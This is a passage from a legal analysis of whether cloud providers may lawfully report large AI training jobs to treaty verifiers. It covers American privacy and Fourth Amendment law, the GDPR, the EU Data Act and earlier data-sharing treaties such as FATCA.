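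These arguments are not very convincing. The protection from lawsuits covers disclosures "under this chapter", which most naturally means the Stored Communications Act. Under the argument about providing the service, any agency could escape the Act by making disclosure a condition of doing business. Congress also listed the exceptions one by one and left out national emergencies. The critics probably had the better case, but the proposal never became a rule, so no court had to decide.

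The same problem could arise on a smaller scale under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. An American provider that needs a licence to serve a Chinese-owned tenant abroad has to name that tenant to the Commerce Department. The provider would be wise to get the tenant's consent first.

### What consent, a subpoena, a statute or a treaty would cure

Consent is the quickest remedy. Section 2702 lets a provider disclose records, and even content, to American or foreign recipients with the customer's lawful consent. A provider could put a consent clause in every contract for a large cluster, but a tenant with something to hide will refuse and go to a provider that doesn't insist. The government could prohibit large rentals to anyone who refuses, though tenants might then argue that they hadn't consented freely. If the operator's customer is a reseller, the reseller's consent may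 not extend to records about the tenants behind it.

A subpoena helps only American authorities, and only with some of the fields. The verifier can't do without the company name, parent company, site, dates and chip-hours, and a subpoena clearly reaches only the name and the dates. The agency also needs power under some other statute to issue one. The Commerce Department has such a power for export control investigations, but collecting regular declarations from a whole industry would stretch that power a long way. CDT mentioned national security letters as another possibility, but these require an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying.

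A new statute would fully solve the problem under the Act, and an existing one could serve as a model. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit organisation, and section 2702 has an exception for those reports. An AI statute could likewise require providers to declare large jobs to a named office, add an exception for those declarations, and specify what providers may send abroad.

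A treaty might not be enough without such a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty requiring each member state to collect declarations would probably be one of these. An agreement the president made without Congress would be weaker still, because it would face the same objection as the 2024 proposal. Implementing legislation would resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but neither a statute nor a treaty can override the Constitution.

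### Routine reporting and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by American authorities. It doesn't bind a foreign government acting alone, so it wouldn't apply if the provider chose to send the declaration abroad. It would apply if an American law required the declaration, whoever received it.

Both the tenant and the provider might object under the Fourth Amendment. The tenant's claim is weaker for most of the nine fields because, under the third-party doctrine, people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A German tenant with no presence in America might have no claim at all, since the Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990)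 that the amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad, though that holding may not extend to records kept in Virginia.

The provider's claim concerns its own business records, and three decisions bear on it.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the most helpful case for a declaration scheme. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the customer, even if no one suspected a crime. The Supreme Court upheld this duty against the banks' objections. It reasoned that the reports were limited in scope and related to a legitimate purpose, and that companies have no unqualified right to conduct their business in secret. It didn't decide the depositors' objection because none of them had shown that they made such transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that a significantly wider reporting duty would raise harder questions.

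In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled against the government. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, arrival and departure dates, room and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed. The Court struck down the inspection power by five votes to four because hotels could not first challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. It left the duty to keep the register in place. The city had also argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, for which the rules on inspection are looser. The Court replied that it had recognised only four such industries, including gun dealing and mining. Cloud computing would have difficulty qualifying as one.

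The closest case to a cloud declaration is about short-term rentals. In 2018 New York City passed an ordinance requiring Airbnb and similar websites to file monthly reports on their listings in the city, with the hosts' names and addresses and details of each rental, so that it could find illegal rentals. In January 2019 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He thought the companies were likely to show that it violated their own Fourth Amendment rights, since it made them hand over data on nearly all their local hosts every month without suspicion of any particular host. The city later accepted a narrower law with quarterly reports.

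The New York decision was a preliminary injunction from a trial court and binds no other judge, but anyone drafting an AI declaration should take it seriously. A monthly list of every cloud customer in America would closely resemble what New York's ordinance required. A report on each job above 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would be closer to the $10,000 rule for banks, because it would leave out almost all customers and the reason for including the rest would be clear. A declaration law could also easily meet the objection in *Patel* by letting a provider have a judge or an independent official review a demand before any penalty applied.

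### Carpenter, Chatrie and the limits of the third-party doctrine

The Supreme Court has been narrowing the third-party doctrine for some kinds of digital record. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. The Court reasoned that the customer had shared the records only in a technical sense, since people can hardly live without a phone, and that the records revealed a great deal about private life.

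The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, holding by six votes to three that obtaining phone location data from Google was a search. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

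The Court rejected the government's argument that a couple of hours of location data was too little to count as a search, holding that the quantity of information is irrelevant where the Fourth Amendment applies. It also rejected the argument based on Chatrie's choice to switch on Google's location service, holding that using an ordinary feature of a phone is not a decision to share one's movements with the police. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes the Court's view that there is "a world of difference" between such data and the bank and telephone records in the older cases.

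The company names, dates and chip-hours in a declaration resemble the bank's records much more than a diary of someone's movements. The provider creates them to charge for its service, and they reveal a company's commercial plans but very little about anyone's private life. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, so most of the specimen should still fall under the third-party doctrine.

Login IP addresses are the exception, because ninety days of them could show roughly where a particular engineer was working each day. Several appeals courts have allowed the government to collect IP addresses without a warrant, partly on the ground that users generate them through their own choices. *Chatrie* weakens that reasoning. The verifier has little need for the addresses, so removing them from the declaration would avoid an argument that the government might lose.

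*Chatrie* also strengthens the protection of customer content. The Court compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court had individuals in mind, but a tenant could make a similar argument about the code and model weights it keeps on a provider's machines.

### Usage metrics and encrypted content

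Before *Chatrie*, Lu (2025) applied the Fourth Amendment to AI computing in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Lu separates usage metrics, such as the computing power a customer buys and the length of a training run, from the encrypted material customers process. Providers keep the metrics for routine business purposes, so customers probably cannot claim constitutional privacy in them. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, because they have taken deliberate steps to keep the provider out.

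Supporters of the encryption argument compare encryption to a lock on a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from reading a letter they lawfully hold. Lu replies that courts have since paid much more attention to how much of their private lives people store digitally, and *Chatrie* is a more recent example. The dispute hardly matters for the specimen declaration, because the provider can fill in all nine fields without decrypting anything.

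Requiring the declaration to state what the tenant was training could raise a Fourth Amendment problem. A private company that searches a customer's files on the government's behalf can become a government agent, and the amendment then applies to its search. Courts have addressed when this happens in cases about child abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for such images. The law required Google to report the images it knew about but not to look for them. By the same reasoning, a provider can report a large job that its billing system has recorded. A duty to inspect the tenant's data for dangerous uses would be much harder to defend.

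Providers may not be able to solve this with their terms of service. Lu describes a split among the courts. One judge held that a Microsoft customer had consented to scans of his cloud folders by accepting the company's terms, while an appeals court held that an email provider's right of access did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. The large cloud companies' terms give customers control of their content and don't clearly warn them of monitoring for the government. A specific clause about declarations would hold up better in court than a general statement that the company cooperates with the law.

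Lu also considers the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually allow a duty to disclose plain commercial facts, such as dates and chip-hours, if it isn't too burdensome. The 2024 proposal came close to requiring a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers, which isn't a plain commercial fact. Lu thinks a duty to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

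Lu's distinction is sound for customers, but it isn't enough on its own because companies also have rights in their own records. The judge in the Airbnb case relied on those rights to block a demand for ordinary business facts, with no encryption at issue. Usage metrics are the safest thing to put in a declaration, but the law would still have to limit how many customers it covers and give providers a way to object. Lu also notes that, with metrics, the information easiest to collect may be less useful for judging how dangerous a model is.

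### The bulk-data rule

Another American rule depends on which country receives the declaration. Since April 2025, the Justice Department's bulk-data rule (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted commercial deals that give certain countries, including China and Russia, access to large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans. The rule also covers many companies and individuals with ties to those countries. It could apply if the verifier were the Chinese government, or an international body whose staff included people working for that government.

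The specimen falls well short of the rule's thresholds. For ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to account numbers or device addresses, the rule applies only to data on more than 100,000 Americans within a year. The thresholds are lower for more sensitive data, down to 100 people for human genomes. The specimen names one contact, probably in Germany, and even a full year of declarations about large jobs would name few people. The rule is also aimed at commercial arrangements such as sales, and a treaty declaration is not a commercial arrangement. The tenant's training data could easily exceed the thresholds if it included medical records, for example, but the declaration does not include the training data.

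A larger scheme could rely on the exemption from the rule's main restrictions for transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule lists existing agreements on aviation, shipping and global health as examples, so an AI treaty that the United States had joined should qualify without an amendment. A provider that sent its customer files to Beijing on its own initiative could not use the exemption. The exemption also doesn't lift the restrictions in the Stored Communications Act, so a provider required to file the same declaration with the Commerce Department would still need the tenant's consent or an Act of Congress.

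## Clearing the declaration under European Union law

Version A moves the specimen job from Virginia to the American provider's data centre in Ireland. In version B, the outcome depended mainly on who received the file, and a chip-hours figure had the same protection as an engineer's name. EU law applies different rules to different parts of the file. The GDPR covers the fields that identify living people. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers other data that cloud providers hold in the EU, but only against access by foreign governments and perhaps international bodies.

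"Foreign" has a narrower meaning in EU data protection law than elsewhere, because that law treats the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as one area. The provider's Irish company could therefore send a declaration to the German government without it counting as an international transfer.

### Which fields are personal data

Recital 14 of the GDPR, an explanatory paragraph in its preamble, excludes data about companies, including their names, legal forms and contact details. The fields about the company and the job therefore normally fall outside the regulation.

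The named contact's details are still personal data, even though that person appears in the file only on the company's behalf. In *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), a Czech applicant had asked the health ministry who signed certain documents about Covid-19 tests on behalf of the companies involved, and the ministry had blacked out the names. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the name, signature and contact details of a company's representative are personal data, even if they are disclosed only to show who may act for the company.

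The ruling didn't prohibit disclosure. According to a summary by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, a country may require its authorities to inform and consult the people concerned first, provided that this is practicable and doesn't restrict public access disproportionately. A cloud provider could easily inform the contact in the specimen, because it has their address.

The same reasoning applies to a billing email that contains an employee's name. A treaty could ask for a shared mailbox instead of the billing email and the named contact, and the verifier could still send its questions there.

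Login IP addresses are harder to classify. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that even an address that changes with each connection can be personal data for a website operator with legal means of finding out who used it. A cloud provider can often identify the user from its own records, since each login belongs to a user account. But an address shared by a whole office and recorded only against the tenant's name might not identify anyone.

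Company fields can also contain personal data. A sole trader's business name may be the trader's own name, although few sole traders rent as many as 16,384 chips. The parent company field is more likely to name a person, because one founder may control a large AI company. A treaty could keep the founder's name out of the file by defining the parent as the highest company in the ownership chain, but the verifier might then miss that the same person controls two apparently separate tenants.

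The verifier does not routinely need the contact, the billing email, the payment source or the IP addresses. Leaving them out removes the personal data except in cases like the founder's, so a declaration with the five remaining fields avoids most of the GDPR.

The rest of the GDPR still matters if the verifier insists on a named person responsible for the job, if its inspectors want to see the records the provider withheld, or if the treaty uses codes in place of names. In September 2025, the Court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them, according to the summary in *Signposts from Luxembourg*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

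### Whether the provider may decide for itself

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. A cloud provider is usually the processor for any personal data in the tenant's files and the controller for the data it uses to run its own business.

The provider uses the named contact to manage its contract, the billing email to send invoices and the payment source to collect payment, so it is normally the controller for all of these. For IP addresses, its role depends on why it keeps the log. It is the controller of login records it keeps to protect its own systems. If it keeps an access log so that the tenant can see what the tenant's engineers did, it is probably a processor for that log, even if the same addresses appear in both.

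The difference affects who can answer a verifier's request. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, covers foreign requests in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). A processor that receives one must tell the controller without undue delay and should follow the controller's instructions. EU or national law can prohibit the processor from telling the controller, but only on important grounds of public interest.

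A processor that sent the access log to a verifier without the tenant's instructions would be deciding how to use the data, so the GDPR would treat it as a controller and it would need its own legal basis. A declaration should therefore draw only on the provider's own account and security records. The same limit applies where an operator sells through a reseller, because the operator may hold details of the reseller's customers only on the reseller's behalf.

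Keeping the account records in America wouldn't avoid any of this. The GDPR applies to processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the computers are. If the provider's Irish subsidiary manages the German tenant's account, the GDPR covers the contact's name even if it is stored in a database in Virginia.

### Why a foreign statute is not a legal obligation

Article 6(1)(c) permits processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), a provider that must report to an authority can rely on this basis only if the obligation comes from EU law or from the law of a member state that binds the controller. An American or Chinese statute doesn't count, even if the provider faces heavy penalties for breaking it.

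Without this limit, any government could create an exception to European data protection by passing a law. The EDPB therefore considers that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis. A provider subject to both EU and foreign law may have to break one to comply with the other.

According to the EDPB, a foreign request may have the effect of a legal obligation if an international agreement with the EU or a member state provides for it and allows foreign authorities to make requests directly to private companies. If the agreement provides only for cooperation between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to its national counterpart.

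An AI agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would be between governments and would not authorise a provider in Ireland to report abroad. Even a treaty that mentioned providers directly would probably need an Irish statute, because Article 29.6 of the Irish constitution makes an international agreement part of domestic law only as the Irish parliament determines. If the EU joined the treaty, it could instead adopt a regulation that bound providers in all 27 member states.

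### What a European statute would have to contain

Article 6(3) requires the law to state the purpose of the processing, to serve an objective of public interest and to be proportionate. It also lists details that the law may include, such as the types of data, the recipients and the storage period. Legislators would be unwise to omit these details from a law for sending people's names abroad.

For version A, a workable provision might require any company that rents out computing power for a job above 10²⁴ operations to declare the job within 30 days after it ends. It would list the fields to declare, name the Irish office that receives them, and let that office or the provider pass them to the verifier only to check compliance with the agreement. It would also set a date for deleting the contact's details and cover resellers.

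The threshold, taken from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, helps with proportionality because it excludes almost all customers, much as it would under the Fourth Amendment. Lawmakers would still have to explain in the statute why it requires a named person when a shared mailbox might be enough.

The closest existing EU duty falls on developers, not cloud providers. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The specimen job would use five times that number if it were a training run. The German tenant might therefore have to notify the Commission about its model, but the provider couldn't use the tenant's duty as a legal basis for its own report.

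### How far the other legal bases reach

A statute could also permit declarations without requiring them. The EDPB considers that Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest, could then apply. The task must also have a basis in EU or national law, so a provider can't rely on this article solely because it believes AI is dangerous.

Consent would be hard to rely on. The German tenant can't consent for the contact, and the contact probably couldn't freely refuse, as an employee whose employer wants the cluster. The EDPB thinks consent will usually be inappropriate when an authority is exercising official powers. The contact could also withdraw consent halfway through the job.

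The EDPB rules out performance of a contract as a legal basis. That basis covers only contracts with the person whose data the company uses, and in version A the contract is with the tenant.

A quarterly declaration of a lawful job would hardly qualify under the GDPR's basis for protecting someone's vital interests. Supporters of an AI agreement might argue that everyone has a vital interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and the GDPR's preamble mentions epidemics and humanitarian emergencies. But the EDPB accepts this basis only in specific and established circumstances, and in principle it lets controllers rely on another person's vital interests only where no other basis is available.

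The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the person whose data is processed must not outweigh it. The EDPB assumes that companies may be able to use this basis to disclose personal data to foreign authorities in exceptional circumstances.

A provider can reasonably argue that disclosing a business contact's name is not very intrusive and that it may have a real commercial interest in answering. For example, it might need a licence under the November 2026 American rule to serve a Chinese-owned tenant. Even then, it would have to ask whether the licence application required a person's name or only the company's.

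The arguments are much weaker for a standing programme. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that sharing information with law enforcement agencies to prevent and prosecute crime was not in principle a legitimate interest of a private company such as Meta, because it was unrelated to the company's commercial activity. Such sharing might be lawful if a legal obligation required it. Verifying compliance with an AI treaty is similarly a government's task. Legitimate interests could support a disclosure about one tenant for a particular reason, but regularly disclosing a list of every large customer's contacts should have a statutory basis.

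### What Article 48 does

Even with an Irish statute as its legal basis, the provider would need a separate ground under Chapter V of the GDPR for the transfer. The EDPB calls this the two-step test.

Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or administrative authority is recognised or enforceable only "if based on an international agreement" between the foreign country and the EU or a member state. Without such an agreement, the American Commerce Department couldn't ask an Irish court to enforce a demand for the contact's name.

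The last words of Article 48 of the GDPR preserve the other grounds for transfer in Chapter V, so the article does not ban compliance with foreign orders, although many people read it that way. The EDPB confirms that whether a foreign order is enforceable is a separate question from whether a company may lawfully answer it. A provider with a legal basis and another transfer ground may answer even if nobody in Europe could compel it to. If a treaty makes the order enforceable but doesn't contain enough safeguards, the provider still needs another ground for the transfer.

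The EDPB interprets the article broadly in other respects. The article covers demands from regulators as well as police and intelligence agencies, even if the foreign authority calls its demand a request. It also covers every way a company might make the data accessible, so a verifier that logged in to a database in Dublin would raise the same problem as one that received a file.

Article 48 covers only authorities "of a third country", so a demand from an international organisation seems to fall outside it. This helps little in practice, because the rest of Chapter V expressly applies to international organisations. Such an organisation would also need a treaty or a statute to compel an Irish company to do anything.

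A foreign government may also order the Irish company's parent to produce the data. In 2013, for example, American investigators obtained a warrant ordering Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Dublin. The Supreme Court found the case moot in 2018, after the CLOUD Act established that such orders can cover data abroad. If the American government ordered the parent in version A to produce the contact's name, and the parent asked its Irish subsidiary for it, Article 48 wouldn't apply. The EDPB treats the subsidiary's reply as an ordinary transfer, which still needs a legal basis and a transfer ground.

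The EDPB notes that an adequacy decision may supply that ground. In such a decision, the European Commission finds that a country or organisation protects personal data adequately. The July 2023 decision for the United States covers companies that join a certification scheme, so a certified parent company could receive the name from Ireland, but the Commerce Department couldn't receive it directly. An American verifier might therefore get European contacts' names more easily through the parent company than through a formal request to Dublin. Getting names this way could harm the treaty's reputation in Europe.

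### The patent organisation's adequacy decision

The European Patent Organisation was the first international organisation to receive an adequacy decision from the Commission, according to the EPO. Agence Europe's *European Commission validates transfer of data with European Patent Organisation* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted the decision on 15 July 2025 and will review it periodically.

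The European Patent Organisation has the privileges and immunities of an international body, as an AI verifier might, so the GDPR doesn't bind it. Inside Privacy's *Adequacy decision for the European Patent Organisation* explains that the organisation adopted its own data protection framework in June 2021, which the Commission then assessed. Companies and patent offices in the EU can now send it personal data without additional safeguards.

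The EDPB reviewed the draft decision and found the organisation's framework largely aligned with EU law. SCL's *EDPB holds recent plenary including opinion on UK adequacy decision* reports that the board concluded the GDPR's transfer rules can work for international organisations while respecting their status. An AI verifier could keep its immunities, but it would have to write rules on people's rights, set up independent supervision and provide a way to complain.

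The precedent is less encouraging on timing and membership. The decision came four years after the patent organisation's new rules. That organisation has its headquarters in Munich and includes every EU country, whereas an AI verifier would probably have the United States and China as leading members, and each might expect to see the other's declarations. The Commission would have to consider where the data went next, because the transfer rules also cover onward transfers. A verifier that kept contacts' names within its own secretariat would have a much better chance of a favourable decision than one that circulated every file to its members.

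### Treaty safeguards and the public-interest exception

Without an adequacy decision, the best ground for the transfer is probably Article 46(2)(a), which covers transfers under a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public bodies. The EDPB accepts that one international agreement can provide both this ground and the legal basis. The EU has already used agreements to send payment and passenger records abroad.

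The agreement would have to protect the people in the records as well as the companies. The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a useful start for protecting commercial secrets, but Article 46 of the GDPR also requires enforceable rights and effective legal remedies for individuals. The contact in Germany could not sue a body that is immune from lawsuits, so they would need another way to have a wrong entry corrected and to challenge its misuse. An independent complaints panel whose decisions bind the verifier might be enough.

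The Commission's standard contractual clauses, which companies often use for transfers, are poorly suited to this declaration. A recipient that signs them accepts obligations towards individuals and European regulators, and a sovereign government or an international organisation with immunity is unlikely to accept those obligations.

If no such safeguards exist, Article 49(1)(d) permits a transfer necessary for "important reasons of public interest". EU law, or the law of the member state that binds the controller, must recognise that interest, so a foreign government's view of its own national interest isn't enough. The GDPR's preamble gives exchanges between tax, competition and financial authorities as examples. If the EU or Ireland had joined an AI agreement, its membership would be good evidence that it recognised the aim of limiting dangerous AI development.

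The exception would suit an urgent question about a suspicious job better than a regular declaration. In its 2018 guidance, the EDPB accepted that the exception isn't formally limited to occasional transfers, but warned against using it for large-scale and systematic ones. A provider with four qualifying jobs a year could argue that sending four business contacts is neither large-scale nor intrusive. But the provider would still be relying on an exception for a permanent system, and the Irish regulator could reasonably ask why the treaty had no safeguards.

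Another exception allows a company to rely on its own compelling legitimate interests. It excludes repetitive transfers, so it can't support regular declarations.

The answer depends a good deal on who the verifier is. The table assumes that the provider already has a legal basis and wants to include the contact's name.

| Who receives the name | Transfer ground available now | What would make it secure |
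|---|---|---|
| German government | None needed | Nothing further |
| British government | Adequacy decision | Nothing further while the decision lasts |
| US agency, directly | At most an exception in a particular case | An agreement with safeguards |
| Chinese agency | At most an exception in a particular case | An agreement with safeguards, which would face close scrutiny |
| New international verifier | At most an exception in a particular case | An adequacy decision, or safeguards in its founding treaty |

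The maximum fine for breaking the transfer rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, most of it for letting staff in China view European users' data without ensuring adequate protection.

### The Data Act and the fields that remain

A declaration with every personal field removed can fall under Article 32 of the Data Act (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023). That article requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU law or the law of the relevant member state.

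Article 32 doesn't ban international transfers. *International governmental access to data*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the Data Act, explains that the article also doesn't cover exchanges between companies. In version A, the Irish subsidiary could report its chip-hours to its American parent without triggering Article 32, though the parent might then receive an American order.

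Unlike the GDPR, Article 32 applies only to data held in the EU, as the Bundesnetzagentur confirms. If the American provider keeps its invoices in Virginia, Article 32 probably doesn't cover the invoice for an Irish job. A provider that expected to make declarations could keep its billing records outside the EU from the start, although that might lead a European customer to choose another provider.

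### Whether a rented cluster and its invoices are covered

The EU Data Act defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain quickly with little help from the provider. Ordinary rented chips fit this definition. A cluster of 16,384 chips that one tenant reserves for 90 days after long negotiations fits less well, and a building that serves a single AI developer may not fit at all. The Act exempts custom-built services from some of its rules on switching between providers, but a custom-built service that meets the definition is still subject to Article 32.

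It is less certain whether the article protects the provider's own records about tenants, although the wording on scope is broad. The relevant chapter applies to "any non-personal data held in the Union" by cloud providers, and the Act defines data as any digital representation of facts or information. A billing database entry that records a German company's chip-hours easily qualifies.

The Act's purpose, however, suggests that Article 32 covers the tenant's code and model weights but not the invoice, which belongs to the provider. The Commission's guidance, *FAQ Data Act* (2026), describes the article as protection for customers who choose to store their data in the EU. The article itself requires a provider to tell the customer when a foreign authority asks for "its data".

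It is less clear whether Article 32 covers the chip-hours. The rules on switching let a customer take metadata generated by its use of the service to a new provider, so usage logs may count as the customer's data under those rules. That definition doesn't extend to Article 32, however, and no court seems to have decided the point. It is safer to assume that Article 32 covers chip-hours, because this reading follows its wording on scope and because dates and chip-hours can reveal a tenant's plans even if the provider recorded them.

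### When Article 32 would stop the declaration

Even on the broad reading, a provider needs to identify a conflict with another law, most likely trade secret law. The Act's preamble also mentions contractual promises of confidentiality and a member state's security interests. If a tenant agreed to the declaration, that would remove the conflict over its own secrets, but not one over national security. An Irish or EU statute requiring the declaration would remove more of the conflict, because EU trade secret law allows disclosures that EU or national law requires.

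A treaty gives a provider the clearest legal basis for complying with a foreign government's order. Article 32 recognises such an order if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, as Article 48 of the GDPR does for personal data. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments help with each other's investigations. An AI agreement that expressly gave verifiers access to providers' records should also qualify.

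If there is a conflict but no treaty, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the authority to give reasons, show that the order is proportionate and make it specific, for example by linking it to certain suspects or infringements. That system must also let a court review the provider's objections and take into account the interests that European law protects.

A routine declaration of every large job would fail the specificity test, because it covers tenants whom nobody suspects of anything. An order about one German company and a suspected breach of export controls might pass. In either case, the provider must supply no more data than necessary and must normally tell the customer beforehand. If the request is for law enforcement, the provider may delay telling the customer for as long as secrecy is necessary.

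The provider can ask a national authority whether the conditions are met, and must ask for an opinion if it thinks the request may affect national security or defence. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, the provider may refuse the request. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur treats opinions on the legal conditions as advisory and opinions on security or defence as binding. A government that had joined an AI agreement could save time by deciding in advance which facilities were too sensitive to declare.

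### International bodies under the Data Act

Article 32 is unclear about international verifiers. The duty to prevent access covers "international and third-country governmental access", and the word "international" could include a body such as the OPCW. The Commission's guidance supports a broad reading, since it advises against defining "government" or "public authority" too narrowly. But the parts of the article on treaties and court review mention only third-country authorities.

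Read literally, the article would require the provider to refuse an international body access whenever that access conflicted with European law, and the provider would have no procedure for granting it. The sensible solution is for the EU or the member state to pass a law providing for declarations to the body, so that no conflict arises. Without such a law, a provider could argue that the whole article concerns only national governments, but the wording makes that argument risky.

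The provider might also offer the declaration voluntarily. The Data Act doesn't apply to voluntary arrangements for exchanging data between private and public entities. This exclusion could help if the tenant had agreed. It seems much less likely to help without the tenant's agreement, because the provider would be giving its customers' secrets to a foreign government despite a rule meant to protect those customers.

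### A national-security purpose does not remove the duty from EU law

A member state might prefer to avoid all these rules by calling the declaration a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to each state. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the Data Act does not affect national powers over security and defence.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in two judgments of October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British orders that made telephone and internet companies send bulk data about their customers' communications to the security agencies. Britain argued that EU law did not cover its agencies' work. The Court held that EU law applied because the orders made private companies process data, even though the purpose was national security. It then held that EU law did not allow general and indiscriminate transmission of the data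 to the agencies.

*La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain similar data. The Court again applied EU law, and it used the GDPR to extend its reasoning to companies that host other people's content. This makes the case more relevant to cloud computing than one about telephone companies alone. The Court also said that measures the state carries out itself, without imposing duties on companies, fall outside these EU rules.

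An Irish law ordering providers to declare their tenants would impose a duty on companies, so it would have to comply with the GDPR as far as it covered personal data, whatever purpose the Irish parliament gave it. This would probably be true even if Ireland described the treaty as foreign policy, because the GDPR's exclusion for foreign policy covers only the activities of member states themselves.

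Such a law could still be valid under these judgments. The British orders covered the communications data of entire populations, from which an agency could work out where people went and whom they knew. The specimen contains one business contact and some login addresses, and a declaration law would apply only to unusually large jobs. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court even allowed general retention for a limited time, with independent review, when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A narrow declaration could be proportionate without such a threat.

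A security purpose might help more when the declaration covers facts about companies. The Data Act preserves member states' powers over national security "regardless of the type of entity entrusted" with the task, and that entity could be a private provider. Ireland could argue that Article 32 doesn't restrict declarations it orders on security grounds. The 2020 judgments don't settle that question because they concerned people's privacy.

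The EDPB notes that data exchanges for national security purposes usually take place between authorities and that these exchanges fall outside the GDPR. EU law would cover the provider's report to an Irish security office, but it might not cover the office's own message to a foreign counterpart.

### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR provisions that apply to version A may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under its original text, information that one party could use to identify a person wouldn't necessarily be personal data for others who hold it.

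The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the institutions could negotiate a final text. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the data protection and online privacy rules.

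In mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned, so providers must apply the existing GDPR. The disputed definition would make little difference to the specimen, because a verifier that receives the contact's name can identify the contact. It would matter more for a declaration that replaced names with codes.

The package would also amend the Data Act. Osborne Clarke's *Data Act* (2025), a copy of the Act marked with the Commission's proposed changes, still lists safeguards against unlawful access to non-personal data among the Act's subjects. A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees would add further oversight provisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Governments that want cloud declarations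 to be lawful across the EU could use the negotiations to clarify whether Article 32 covers a provider's billing records and how it applies to international bodies.

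## How earlier treaties sent Europeans' customer records abroad

European companies already send customer records to foreign governments under international agreements. Banks report account holders, a Belgian network supplies payment messages, and airlines hand over passenger details. Europeans have challenged all three arrangements, and the outcomes are the best available guide to what an AI agreement would have to contain for the records in version A to leave Ireland.

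### Bank accounts

The United States taxes its citizens even if they live abroad. To find their foreign accounts, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010. It requires banks around the world to identify American customers, and those that refuse face a 30% deduction from certain payments from the United States. Reporting straight to Washington could have broken European privacy laws, so the US government signed agreements under which banks report to their national tax office, which sends the data to the United States. Belgium signed in April 2014.

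SPF Finances' *Traitement de vos données personnelles dans le cadre de FATCA*, a notice from the Belgian finance ministry, describes how bank customers' records reach the United States each year. Each bank looks for signs that a customer is American, such as a US birthplace or address, and treats anyone who ignores its questions as American. By 30 June it sends the ministry these customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers, balances and investment income. The ministry forwards the file, which covers companies as well as individuals, to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by 30 September.

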